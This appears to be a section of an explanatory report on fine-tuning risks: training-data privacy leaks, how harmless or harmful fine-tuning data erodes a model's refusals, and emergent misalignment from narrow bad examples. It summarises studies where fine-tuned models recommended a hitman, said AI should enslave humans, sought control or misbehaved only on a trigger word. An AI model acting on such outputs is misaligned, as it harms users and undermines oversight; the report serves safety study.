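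Besides a name, this tester needed a copy of the model that they could fine-tune, and they had to know what kind of information it had learned and in what format. They didn't need any real private records. The effect was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random answers, so it probably depends partly on the regular patterns companies use to build email addresses from names.

Both studies imply that a privacy test applies only to the version of the model tested. A company could fine-tune a model on a dataset with no personal information and still release one that leaks more private information than the model it downloaded. If someone then finds a private address in the output, searching the company's fine-tuning dataset won't explain where it came from.

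### Detecting a record is easier than recovering it

Membership inference can work well on models from which a tester can extract little training data. In one part of their audit, Noor and colleagues used a membership test that separated training examples from others with an AUC above 0.96 on several models. The test's scores were barely better than random guessing at predicting which training examples would leak, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.5 for guessing. A simpler score based on the loss did better, at 0.69.

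A successful membership test therefore shows that a record affected the model, but not that anyone can read it. Knowing that a record was in the dataset can still do harm. If every record belongs to a patient at an HIV clinic, learning that someone is in the dataset reveals their diagnosis.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a training method with a mathematical limit on how much any one example can affect the model. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of models that training might produce, it guarantees that:

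P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training process, which includes some randomness. The formula means that adding or removing Anna Huber's letter can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, often 0.00001. If ε (epsilon) and δ were both 0, her letter would make no difference. The limit on its influence grows quickly with ε, from a factor of about 7 at ε = 2 to about 400 at ε = 6.

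Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that her letter was in the training data. If we ignore δ, a model trained at ε = 2 could raise that estimate to at most about 7%, and one trained at ε = 6 could raise it to at most about 80%. Real attacks usually reveal far less than these worst cases.

To do this, the software caps the size of each example's gradient, which researchers call clipping, and adds random noise before it updates the weights. Noor and colleagues tested whether clipping alone was enough. It delayed leaks in some models, but Llama 3.2 1B still reproduced every detail that appeared 50 times. When they also added noise, at ε = 5, they extracted none of the details from any of the four models.

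The formula can't explain that result for the most repeated details, because it protects single records and its guarantee weakens as a person's records multiply. Fifty copies of a record at ε = 5 have a combined ε of 250, which provides no useful limit. The absence of leaks at that frequency is an experimental finding, and a stronger attack might find some.

It also made the models much less accurate at their task, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another by choosing among three possible answers. Llama's accuracy fell from 79% with ordinary fine-tuning to 47%. The accuracy of VaultGemma, a model whose developers had also used differential privacy in pre-training, fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing. Those two models may have leaked nothing partly because they had learned so little. Gemma 2 2B also leaked nothing, but its accuracy fell less, from 87% to 74%.

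The loss of quality from differential privacy also varies by task. Noor and colleagues kept the learning rate the same for a fair comparison, while Szep and colleagues raised it and used larger batches for differential privacy. At ε = 6, their model lost little quality on the discharge letters, but its score on the pathology reports fell from 0.86 to 0.55, and its accuracy at classifying the financial documents fell from 87% to 75%.

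### Unlearning and preference training

Unlearning tries to remove chosen information from a model that has already trained on it. Szep and colleagues used a method that lowers the scores of the tokens in chosen names and trains the model towards the adjusted predictions. They also tried preference training, which uses pairs of passages to teach the model to prefer a version with personal details masked over the original.

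They compared both with differential privacy at ε = 6 on the discharge letters, using Llama 3.2 1B. The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three to five runs, with the name's first letter as a hint:

| Training | Quality of follow-up plans | Right names | Any name in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.52 | 25 | 9,638 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 46 | 9,835 |
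| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 27 | 7,013 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 29 | 10,066 |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 31 | 6,930 |

(Quality is a measure of how similar the model's plans were to the doctors' plans.)

Szep and colleagues describe the best result, a fall from 46 correct names to 27, as only about a 40% reduction. But the base model got 25 right without seeing the letters, so most of the remaining 27 could be guesses. The benefit is also uncertain because, without the one unusual run, the average for ordinary fine-tuning would be 34, not far above any of the alternatives.

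The ranking changed when Szep and colleagues used an 8-billion-weight model, which they trained once with each method. Preference training cut the number of correct names to 3, compared with 48 for ordinary fine-tuning, 50 for differential privacy and 51 for unlearning. The base model scored 83, so a score as low as 3 suggests that the model had learned to avoid writing names in general. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the weights no longer contain the names. The researchers didn't test whether more fine-tuning would bring the names back, as it did with the Enron addresses.

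The researchers applied unlearning to 20% of the names and tested it on others, so they measured whether forgetting some people made the model forget the rest. This is harder than forgetting only the people named in a deletion request. Li and colleagues used a different unlearning method on Enron addresses, then tried to restore the forgotten ones by fine-tuning the model. Moderate unlearning left 71% of the addresses recoverable and stronger unlearning left 32%, and in both cases fine-tuning restored almost no others. Information removed by unlearning may therefore be harder to restore than information forgotten through training on unrelated text, even when unlearning leaves a good deal behind.

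### EU law and deletion requests

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data still contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that it sometimes does, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though the weights are only numbers. Scatter Lab argued the opposite about Lee Luda's model.

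A company can call its model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it about people in its training data is insignificant. This applies both to data extracted directly from the model and to data that appears in answers to users' questions, whether or not the user is looking for it. Authorities must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model built to reproduce a person can't be called anonymous, and the EDPB gives the example of one fine-tuned to mimic someone's voice. The same reasoning presumably applies to a DreamBooth model of someone's face.

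For other models, the authorities decide case by case. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the lawyer Nils Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" in the opinion and 161 of "may" or "might", and expects national authorities to reach different conclusions. The experiments could easily support different conclusions. A regulator could reasonably cite the email addresses that Furukawa and Oprea recovered, while a hospital could cite the finding that a base model guessed names nearly as well as the hospital's own model.

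If a company processed someone's data unlawfully, that person can ask for the data to be deleted, and an authority can order deletion without a request. The authority can require the company to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as a possible remedy and lists output filters and unlearning among the measures that can reduce the risk to individuals.

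Deleting a record from the dataset protects the person only in future versions of the model. A filter can stop the current version from showing an address to users, but it doesn't affect copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. Retraining from the base model without the record removes its influence, provided that the base model was never trained on it. This is often realistic for a fine-tuned model. Each of Szep's fine-tuning runs took at most 24 hours on a single data-centre chip, whereas repeating the pre-training of a large model to remove one person's data would be far too expensive.

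Someone who makes a request may also struggle to show that the model memorised anything about them. The EDPB suggests that companies let people report such cases and explain how to reproduce them. A patient is unusually well placed to do this, because they may have the letter and can prompt the model with the words before their name. If the model outputs the name, the hospital should run the same test on the base model before anyone concludes that fine-tuning caused it.

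## Why can fine-tuning weaken a model's refusals, even when the data is harmless?

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce a model's refusals, and the ability to refuse seems easier to damage than most of a model's other abilities. Harmless data can therefore weaken refusals by accident. The effect ranges from no change to a model that answers most harmful requests, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

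### GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

The best-known demonstration comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on several datasets and sent each version 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating, before and after fine-tuning:

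| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions with each dataset.)

This is a strict version of what most later studies call the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

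The test included none of the harmful training examples, so the models had generalised from ten answers to many other harmful requests. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the ten examples took five weight updates. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on them cost less than 20 cents.

That result is easy to explain, since the examples taught the models to comply. Alpaca and Dolly did less damage, but that damage is harder to explain because both are ordinary collections of instructions and answers, about 52,000 in Alpaca and 15,000 in Dolly. The versions in this experiment also left out safety-related questions.

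### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old, so their rates say little about current models. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, ran a similar test on four later ones, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from 2025. They used LoRA and one epoch (one pass through the data) on up to five harmless datasets, then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The last five columns show the change in percentage points:

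| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Fine-tuning on Dolly greatly reduced refusals in every model, while maths data had very little effect. Code data left Llama 3.2 refusing only 14% of harmful requests but made no real difference to Qwen3. Each figure comes from a single run, so changes of a few points could be due to chance, but most of the other changes are too large for chance to explain.

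The averages also don't show how widely refusal rates varied between tests. After training on medical data, Llama 3.1 refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another.

In a more realistic case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on a standard safety test fell from 87% to 57.5%. A developer who checked only the medical score would have missed the drop in refusals.

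They also trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals on a general safety test fell by only 4 points, but on prompts about unfair lending, the share of responses that used characteristics such as sex or religion as justifications rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The researchers say refusals on these prompts collapsed too, which seems too strong because the model refused only 8.3% of them before this training. The percentages are consistent with a test of just 24 prompts, and past loan decisions may themselves be biased, so this is weak evidence about harmless data. But it illustrates how a general safety test can miss the failure that matters most for a particular use.

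The problem also affects models that take spoken input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks on one such model, Kimi-Audio, by 53 points on one test. The model's score on a reasoning test fell by only 5 points.

### The first few words of an answer

Models write one token at a time, so the opening words of an answer, such as "I can't help with that" or "Here are some ways", usually determine whether it goes on to refuse or help. One explanation is therefore that safety training could produce most refusals by changing little more than those first few words. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this among the main explanations and traces it to 2025 work by Qi and others.

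If that is right, harmless data could undo refusals quite easily. An ordinary set of questions and answers contains few refusals or none, so nearly every example raises the probability of opening with an answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal to 95% of harmful requests, which is odds of 19 to 1. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a direct opening by 20, the model will refuse just under half the time. It will have learned only to start its answers differently, without learning anything new about the harmful subject.

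An earlier experiment by Qi and colleagues fits this account. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on ten examples that had no toxic content but taught the models to put obedience first and to agree before answering. After enough epochs, the share of worst-rated answers rose from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for Llama 2. But the examples also gave the models a new, obedient identity, and the test requests addressed them by its name, so the experiment can't show how much agreeing first contributed on its own.

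*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) points to a similar weakness near the model's output, at the stage that determines whether it answers or refuses. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples from Alpaca raised the attack success rate of two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 from 0% to about 60% and 86%. Two other learned skills declined much less. One would expect this if refusals depended on a few early words and the other skills did not.

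However, maths answers don't open with refusals either, and maths data hardly affected any of the four models Seth's group tested. The account also doesn't explain why the same code data ruined Llama 3.2's refusals but left Qwen3's intact. The first few words probably matter a lot, but something else must determine how much a given dataset changes them.

### New training overwrites old

Another explanation is that the model forgets its safety training as it learns something new. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and adapts methods for stopping models from forgetting earlier tasks.

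Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a safety-trained model's weights without training it on any new data. As they increased the noise, the model lost its refusals well before its general usefulness. This is the best evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, and it shows that a change to the weights can damage safety even if the change has nothing to do with safety.

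In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) conclude that the loss of safety comes from the new content in the training data, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning. They had a model, Llama 3.2 1B, write its own answers to the questions in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, then fine-tuned it on those answers. It ended up far less harmful than the same model trained on the original answers, and with Dolly's questions it became slightly safer after the first epoch.

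The two experiments are easy to reconcile because a model's own answers are already close to what it would predict, so training on them probably changes the weights very little. Fraser's experiment therefore can't separate the effect of what the new answers contain from the effect of how much they change the weights.

A study of toxic language offers a different way to test the forgetting account. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, gave models 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abuse, and used a classifier to count hateful responses. (The same three researchers later counted the deepfake models on Civitai.) They tested models before the developer's assistant training, after it, and after a further round of LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly:

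| Model | Before assistant training | After assistant training | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning on Dolly made five of the six models more toxic, though the dataset wasn't meant to contain toxic material. The researchers suggest that if the models were forgetting their assistant training, each should drift back towards its toxicity rate before that training. If they were picking up patterns from Dolly, they should all end up at about the same rate.

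They leave that comparison to future work, but their figures allow a rough version of it. After fine-tuning on Dolly, all six rates lie between 5.8% and 8.8%, much closer together than before. Gemma 2B also went well past its original rate, and Llama 2 moved slightly further from its own. These results fit learning from Dolly better than simple forgetting. But the rates before assistant training were also fairly close together, so both explanations would lead to similar results for most of these models.

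Mixing safety examples into the new data reduces the damage. That fits the forgetting account, but safety examples would probably help whatever the cause.

### When the safety data and the new data are alike

Updating a model on one prompt also changes its answers to other prompts, by an amount that depends on how strongly the prompts are linked, as with the engineers and surgeons in the toy example. The damage to refusals should therefore depend on how the new data relates to the safety training data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that refusals are most at risk when the two datasets are similar, because a model that learned to refuse from a narrow range of examples has no other basis for refusing.

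Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did the safety training themselves. They took a version of Llama 2 7B that had none, taught it to follow instructions, and added 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They picked these for being similar or dissimilar to the dataset that would come next, judging by the model's internal representations of each example, or picked them at random. They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. These are the shares of harmful responses at the end:

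| Safety examples | Similarity to the new data | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | High | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 | Random choice | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 | Low | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 | High | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | Random choice | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 | Low | 45.3% | 47.7% |

Dissimilar safety data always did better than similar data, but only by 3 to 7 points. The larger gap in the paper's summary, 10.33 points, matches a run in which the researchers also mixed safety examples into Alpaca. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests, so a gap of 5 points would be 15 requests. With 1,000 safety examples, the randomly chosen set did worst after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

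The amount of safety data seems to have mattered more. With the full set of almost 7,800 safety examples, the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3%, lower than with any of the selected sets. The model with no safety training became slightly less harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca, going from 63.3% to 55.3%. Alpaca thus moved the safest and least safe models closer together, much as Dolly did with toxicity.

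By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that attacks succeeded least often after fine-tuning on ORCA, another general collection of instructions and the most similar of three datasets to a public set of safety data. The model's attack success rate stayed at 0.2% or below after fine-tuning on samples from ORCA, compared with 16% after Dolly and 18% after Alpaca. All three datasets had very little similarity to the safety data (0.013 for ORCA on a scale where 1 means identical), and the researchers doubt that similarity alone could explain the result.

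These studies don't directly contradict each other, because they measured similarity differently, and one varied the safety data while the other varied the new data. Similarity may still matter for individual examples, since a small share of a harmless dataset seems to cause most of the damage. But it looks like a weak predictor of a whole dataset's effect.

### How much the results vary

Many of these comparisons depend on differences of a few points, and safety scores can vary by more than that for trivial reasons. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on equal-sized versions of Dolly and Alpaca, repeated every run with five random seeds, and tested the models after each of five epochs. Including the runs on the model's own answers, they tested 150 versions on 440 harmful requests.

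Training on the original answers made the models substantially more harmful in every combination of model and dataset. But after four epochs on Dolly, one copy of Llama might answer 73% of the requests and another 82%, even if only the random seed differed. The same model also scored differently when the researchers repeated the test, and fine-tuned models' scores varied more than the original models' scores.

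Training for more epochs either increased the harm or left it at the same raised level, whereas Qi and colleagues had found that extra epochs on Alpaca didn't necessarily increase it. A higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, raised Llama's average score but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

It is unclear which versions of the models Fraser's study fine-tuned. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions without that training. If the researchers used those versions, the models had less safety training to lose, and the results are better evidence that the measurements are noisy than that fine-tuning weakens refusals.

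A model can answer a harmful request without producing harmful content. In one of Fraser's examples, two answers to a request for hate speech both counted as failures, though a fine-tuned Llama's was essentially harmless and Mistral's was highly toxic.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, looked for features of a dataset that make a model easier to attack. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on six datasets and measured how often three automated attacks got past its refusals:

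| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 20.4% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| First harmful dataset | 42.5% |
| Second harmful dataset | 61.7% |

The harmless datasets made almost no difference. The rates are consistent with a test of 80 requests per attack, so even the rise of 2.9 percentage points for law amounts to about seven more successes in 240 attempts. One likely reason for the small effect is that the researchers stopped training once the loss fell to a set level, possibly before the weights had changed much.

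They also compared the attack success rates with features such as toxicity, sentiment, length and variety of vocabulary. This comparison covers only six datasets, and the two harmful ones differ greatly from the rest, so nearly any feature those two share would appear to predict vulnerability.

The type of request can matter as much as the type of data. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, fine-tuned three models on 1,000 harmless examples of one task at a time and tested them on 205 harmful requests. Plain requests for harmful text barely changed, staying between 0% and 4% in every case. Requests for harmful code changed much more:

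| Model | Before | After code data | After translation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 48% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 90% | 26% |

Translation data made all three models safer on these requests. There were only about 50 requests of each type, so the smaller changes may be chance, but the jumps for GPT-4o-mini and Llama are hard to explain that way. A test using only requests for harmful text would not have shown them. The study is one of the few to include commercial models, though both have long been out of date. The newer models in Seth's experiments have 8 billion weights or fewer, so it is uncertain how far any of these results apply to the largest current models.

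### Are the training settings to blame?

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the harm from benign data comes from poor training settings. A high learning rate makes each update to the model's weights larger, and a small batch (the group of examples used for each update) makes the updates more erratic. Either can move the weights further from their values after safety training. With better settings, the attack success rate of Llama 2 fine-tuned on Dolly fell from 16.0% to 4.6%, and its instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, better settings reduced the attack success rate from 18.5% to 8.1% but slightly lowered the instruction-following score.

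Researchers agree on the direction of this effect. Qi and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. But they got their main Llama 2 results with the officially recommended settings, so a careless choice of settings can't explain those results.

Better settings were also less effective on the two other model families that Kim's group compared. The table shows results after Dolly:

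| Model | Attack success, ordinary settings | Attack success, best settings | Score on harmless requests, ordinary → best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3 | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9 → 77.6 |

The improvements are large, but Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 still answered many harmful requests, and all three models did worse on complex harmless ones. In a harder test that disguised requests to get past refusals, attacks still succeeded 49% to 67% of the time under the best settings. The comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so some of the remaining weakness may have already been there.

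A year later, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate weakened refusals much more, as Kim's group would predict, but it also generally gave better accuracy on the task. People normally choose settings by accuracy alone, so they will tend to pick the ones that weaken refusals more. Mistral 7B became substantially less safe even at the lower rate. It was already the least safe of the three before fine-tuning, when it answered 65.5% of harmful requests on one test.

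Fine-tuning with LoRA doesn't reliably preserve refusals. In Kim's experiments, LoRA reduced the attack success rate against Llama 2 after fine-tuning on Dolly to 3.7%, presumably because it limits how far the weights can move. But Seth's group used LoRA throughout, and refusals still fell by 26 to 44 points after fine-tuning on the same dataset. They used one fixed recipe for all their models, so more careful settings might have led to a smaller drop.

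Training settings thus explain much of the harm, and probably most of it for Llama 2. They don't explain why ORCA was harmless and Dolly wasn't, or why the same recipe affected Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 so differently.

### Models that people share

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually doesn't know the settings or data used, so they can't check whether either is likely to have weakened its refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes this as a supply-chain risk, since organisations may reuse public models without repeating the original safety training.

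Hawkins and colleagues tested 12 popular models that members of the public had fine-tuned and posted on Hugging Face, which together had more than 60,000 downloads in a month. The models' toxicity rates were hard to guess from their descriptions. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 produced hateful text in response to 10.0% of the prompts, up from 6.3% for the original, but a version of Gemma 2 with its refusals deliberately removed did so for only 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for the original. Two versions of Llama 3.1, one tuned for Chinese and one for German, didn't differ clearly from the original overall, but on the most provocative prompts the Chinese version was more toxic than the original and the German version was less toxic.

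None of the 12 models came with published safety test results. One version of Phi-3, with about 3,000 downloads that month, was nearly three times as toxic as Microsoft's original, and users could not have learned this from its documentation.

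## Why can narrow bad examples change behaviour on unrelated subjects?

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand bad examples about one subject can make it give harmful answers about many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The most likely reason is that the examples strengthen something general the model had already learned, such as how a malicious character talks. Strengthening this seems to be an easier way to fit the data than learning to misbehave on only one subject. Several groups have reproduced the effect, but its size depends heavily on the model, the dataset and the test.

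An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to people who didn't ask for anything harmful. This differs from weakened refusals, where a model helps people who make harmful requests.

### The insecure code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer was code with a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer change the copy.

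The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. It recommended a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, a later model, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect.

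GPT-4o also graded the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it matched human values, according to the paper's supplement. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 on values.

Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked for replies formatted as Python code, even in models that had seemed unaffected by the plain questions. The researchers could train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the user's message, so a test without that word would miss the problem.

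### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning changes many things at once, so the 20% figure doesn't by itself show that the security flaws caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of comparison model, and none became misaligned in a similar way.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so programming data, or fine-tuning as such, is unlikely to be the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the secure and insecure datasets share fewer than 5% of their prompts, so the secure-code models are not quite a matched control.

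Another kind of model learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a security class. This comparison is the most informative because the target answers were the same. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the changed behaviour on unrelated subjects, so the context in which the model learns to write it must matter.

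The remaining models learned only to comply with harmful requests, and they didn't show the same misalignment on ordinary questions. The insecure-code models did show it, but they typically went on refusing openly harmful requests, so a simple loss of refusals can't explain their misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *An Emergent Mirage*. A model they trained on risky financial advice gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests.

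### Bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice has the same kind of effect as fine-tuning it on bad code, and the effect is often larger. Betley and colleagues cite work by Turner and others, who fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. One of the sports examples tells a kayaker that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary. Models fine-tuned on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

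In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, maths and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any subject made GPT-4o misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more satirical responses, which the grading treated as incoherent.

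The effect also appears in much smaller models that anyone can download. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four of them on good or subtly harmful advice in three subjects. These are the shares of misaligned answers to the same eight questions, after good advice and after harmful advice:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Security |
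|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% / 22.9% | 0.0% / 23.8% | 0.0% / 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% / 20.7% | 0.0% / 21.3% | 0.4% / 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% / 27.5% | 0.4% / 16.7% | 0.0% / 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% / 35.0% | 0.0% / 25.4% | 0.0% / 27.1% |

Each rate comes from about 240 answers, so 0.4% is a single answer. The gaps between good and harmful advice are far too large to be chance, which is strong evidence that the content of the advice causes the effect.

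Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when only some of the examples are bad. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong for health, and 75% for code. An ordinary company dataset with occasional mistakes would probably fall well below either level. The researchers warn against assuming that lower shares are safe, since in earlier work deliberate poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

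### Models without safety training

Emergent misalignment does not seem to be only a loss of safety training, because it also occurs in a model that never had any. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an internal version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, on wrong answers. Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 7% on their misalignment test, mostly because of a few failures such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o was after the same training.

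Betley and colleagues also tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pre-trained. It answered every question with code, so they had to place their questions inside a small web program. Training on insecure code made this model misaligned too, while training on secure code did not. The misalignment rates are less reliable than those for GPT-4o because an answer in code can be both insecure and hostile, which makes it hard to separate the trained behaviour from its spread. Still, both experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on safety training.

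### A bad character inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler patterns called features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested what each one did.

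The most powerful feature is called the "toxic persona" because it responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers rarer. Several of the other leading features related to sarcasm.

On this account, a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad medical advice, so making the model talk more like a villain lowers the loss on the bad examples. This change also makes the model talk more like a villain about crime, power and other people.

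Different datasets also seem to bring out different characters. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give advice that would hurt the user.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on their four models, choosing around 30 promising features in each. Adding the best one to Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had changed most during training did almost nothing in the three models where the team tried this, so a feature's meaning does matter, although only a fifth of the chosen features worked.

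Adding a feature to a model can show that the feature causes misalignment, but not that fine-tuning works through it. Subtracting the feature from a misaligned model is a better test, and the results were mixed. Subtracting one feature reduced Gemma 2's misalignment to about 1% in all three subjects, but subtracting the features that had been most effective at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently remove it. The features that fine-tuning had strengthened most were also not the most effective ones to add. The villain account is probably broadly right, but a single "toxic persona" looks too simple an explanation for these models.

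### The intent that the data implies

Betley and colleagues favour an explanation based on intent. Someone who secretly puts a security flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes the same code for a security class is not. Training on the first kind of example could therefore make the model more likely to produce anything else a malicious author might write.

A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's predictions blend those of two authors, a helpful one weighted 99% and a malicious one weighted 1%. The helpful author leaves a flaw in 5% of programs and the malicious one in 80%. Since 80% is 16 times 5%, each flawed program in the training data multiplies the odds of the malicious author by 16. That author's weight rises from 1% to 14% after one example, 72% after two and 98% after three. If the user had asked for flawed code, both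 authors would have supplied it, so the example would favour neither. Real training is much slower and does not explicitly track authors, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

The team found further support in a dataset with no advice or code. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, which led it to use numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned another copy on the resulting 14,927 sequences. That copy became misaligned, whereas copies trained on sequences from an ordinary or explicitly helpful GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment. The effect was strongest when the test questions imitated the format of the training data.

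The teaching control fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Its prompts always included a request for insecure code, so the model could have learned to write such code only when requested. Its answers to ordinary questions would then stay the same, whatever intent the examples implied. A stronger test would keep the requests the same and vary only the apparent motive behind the answers.

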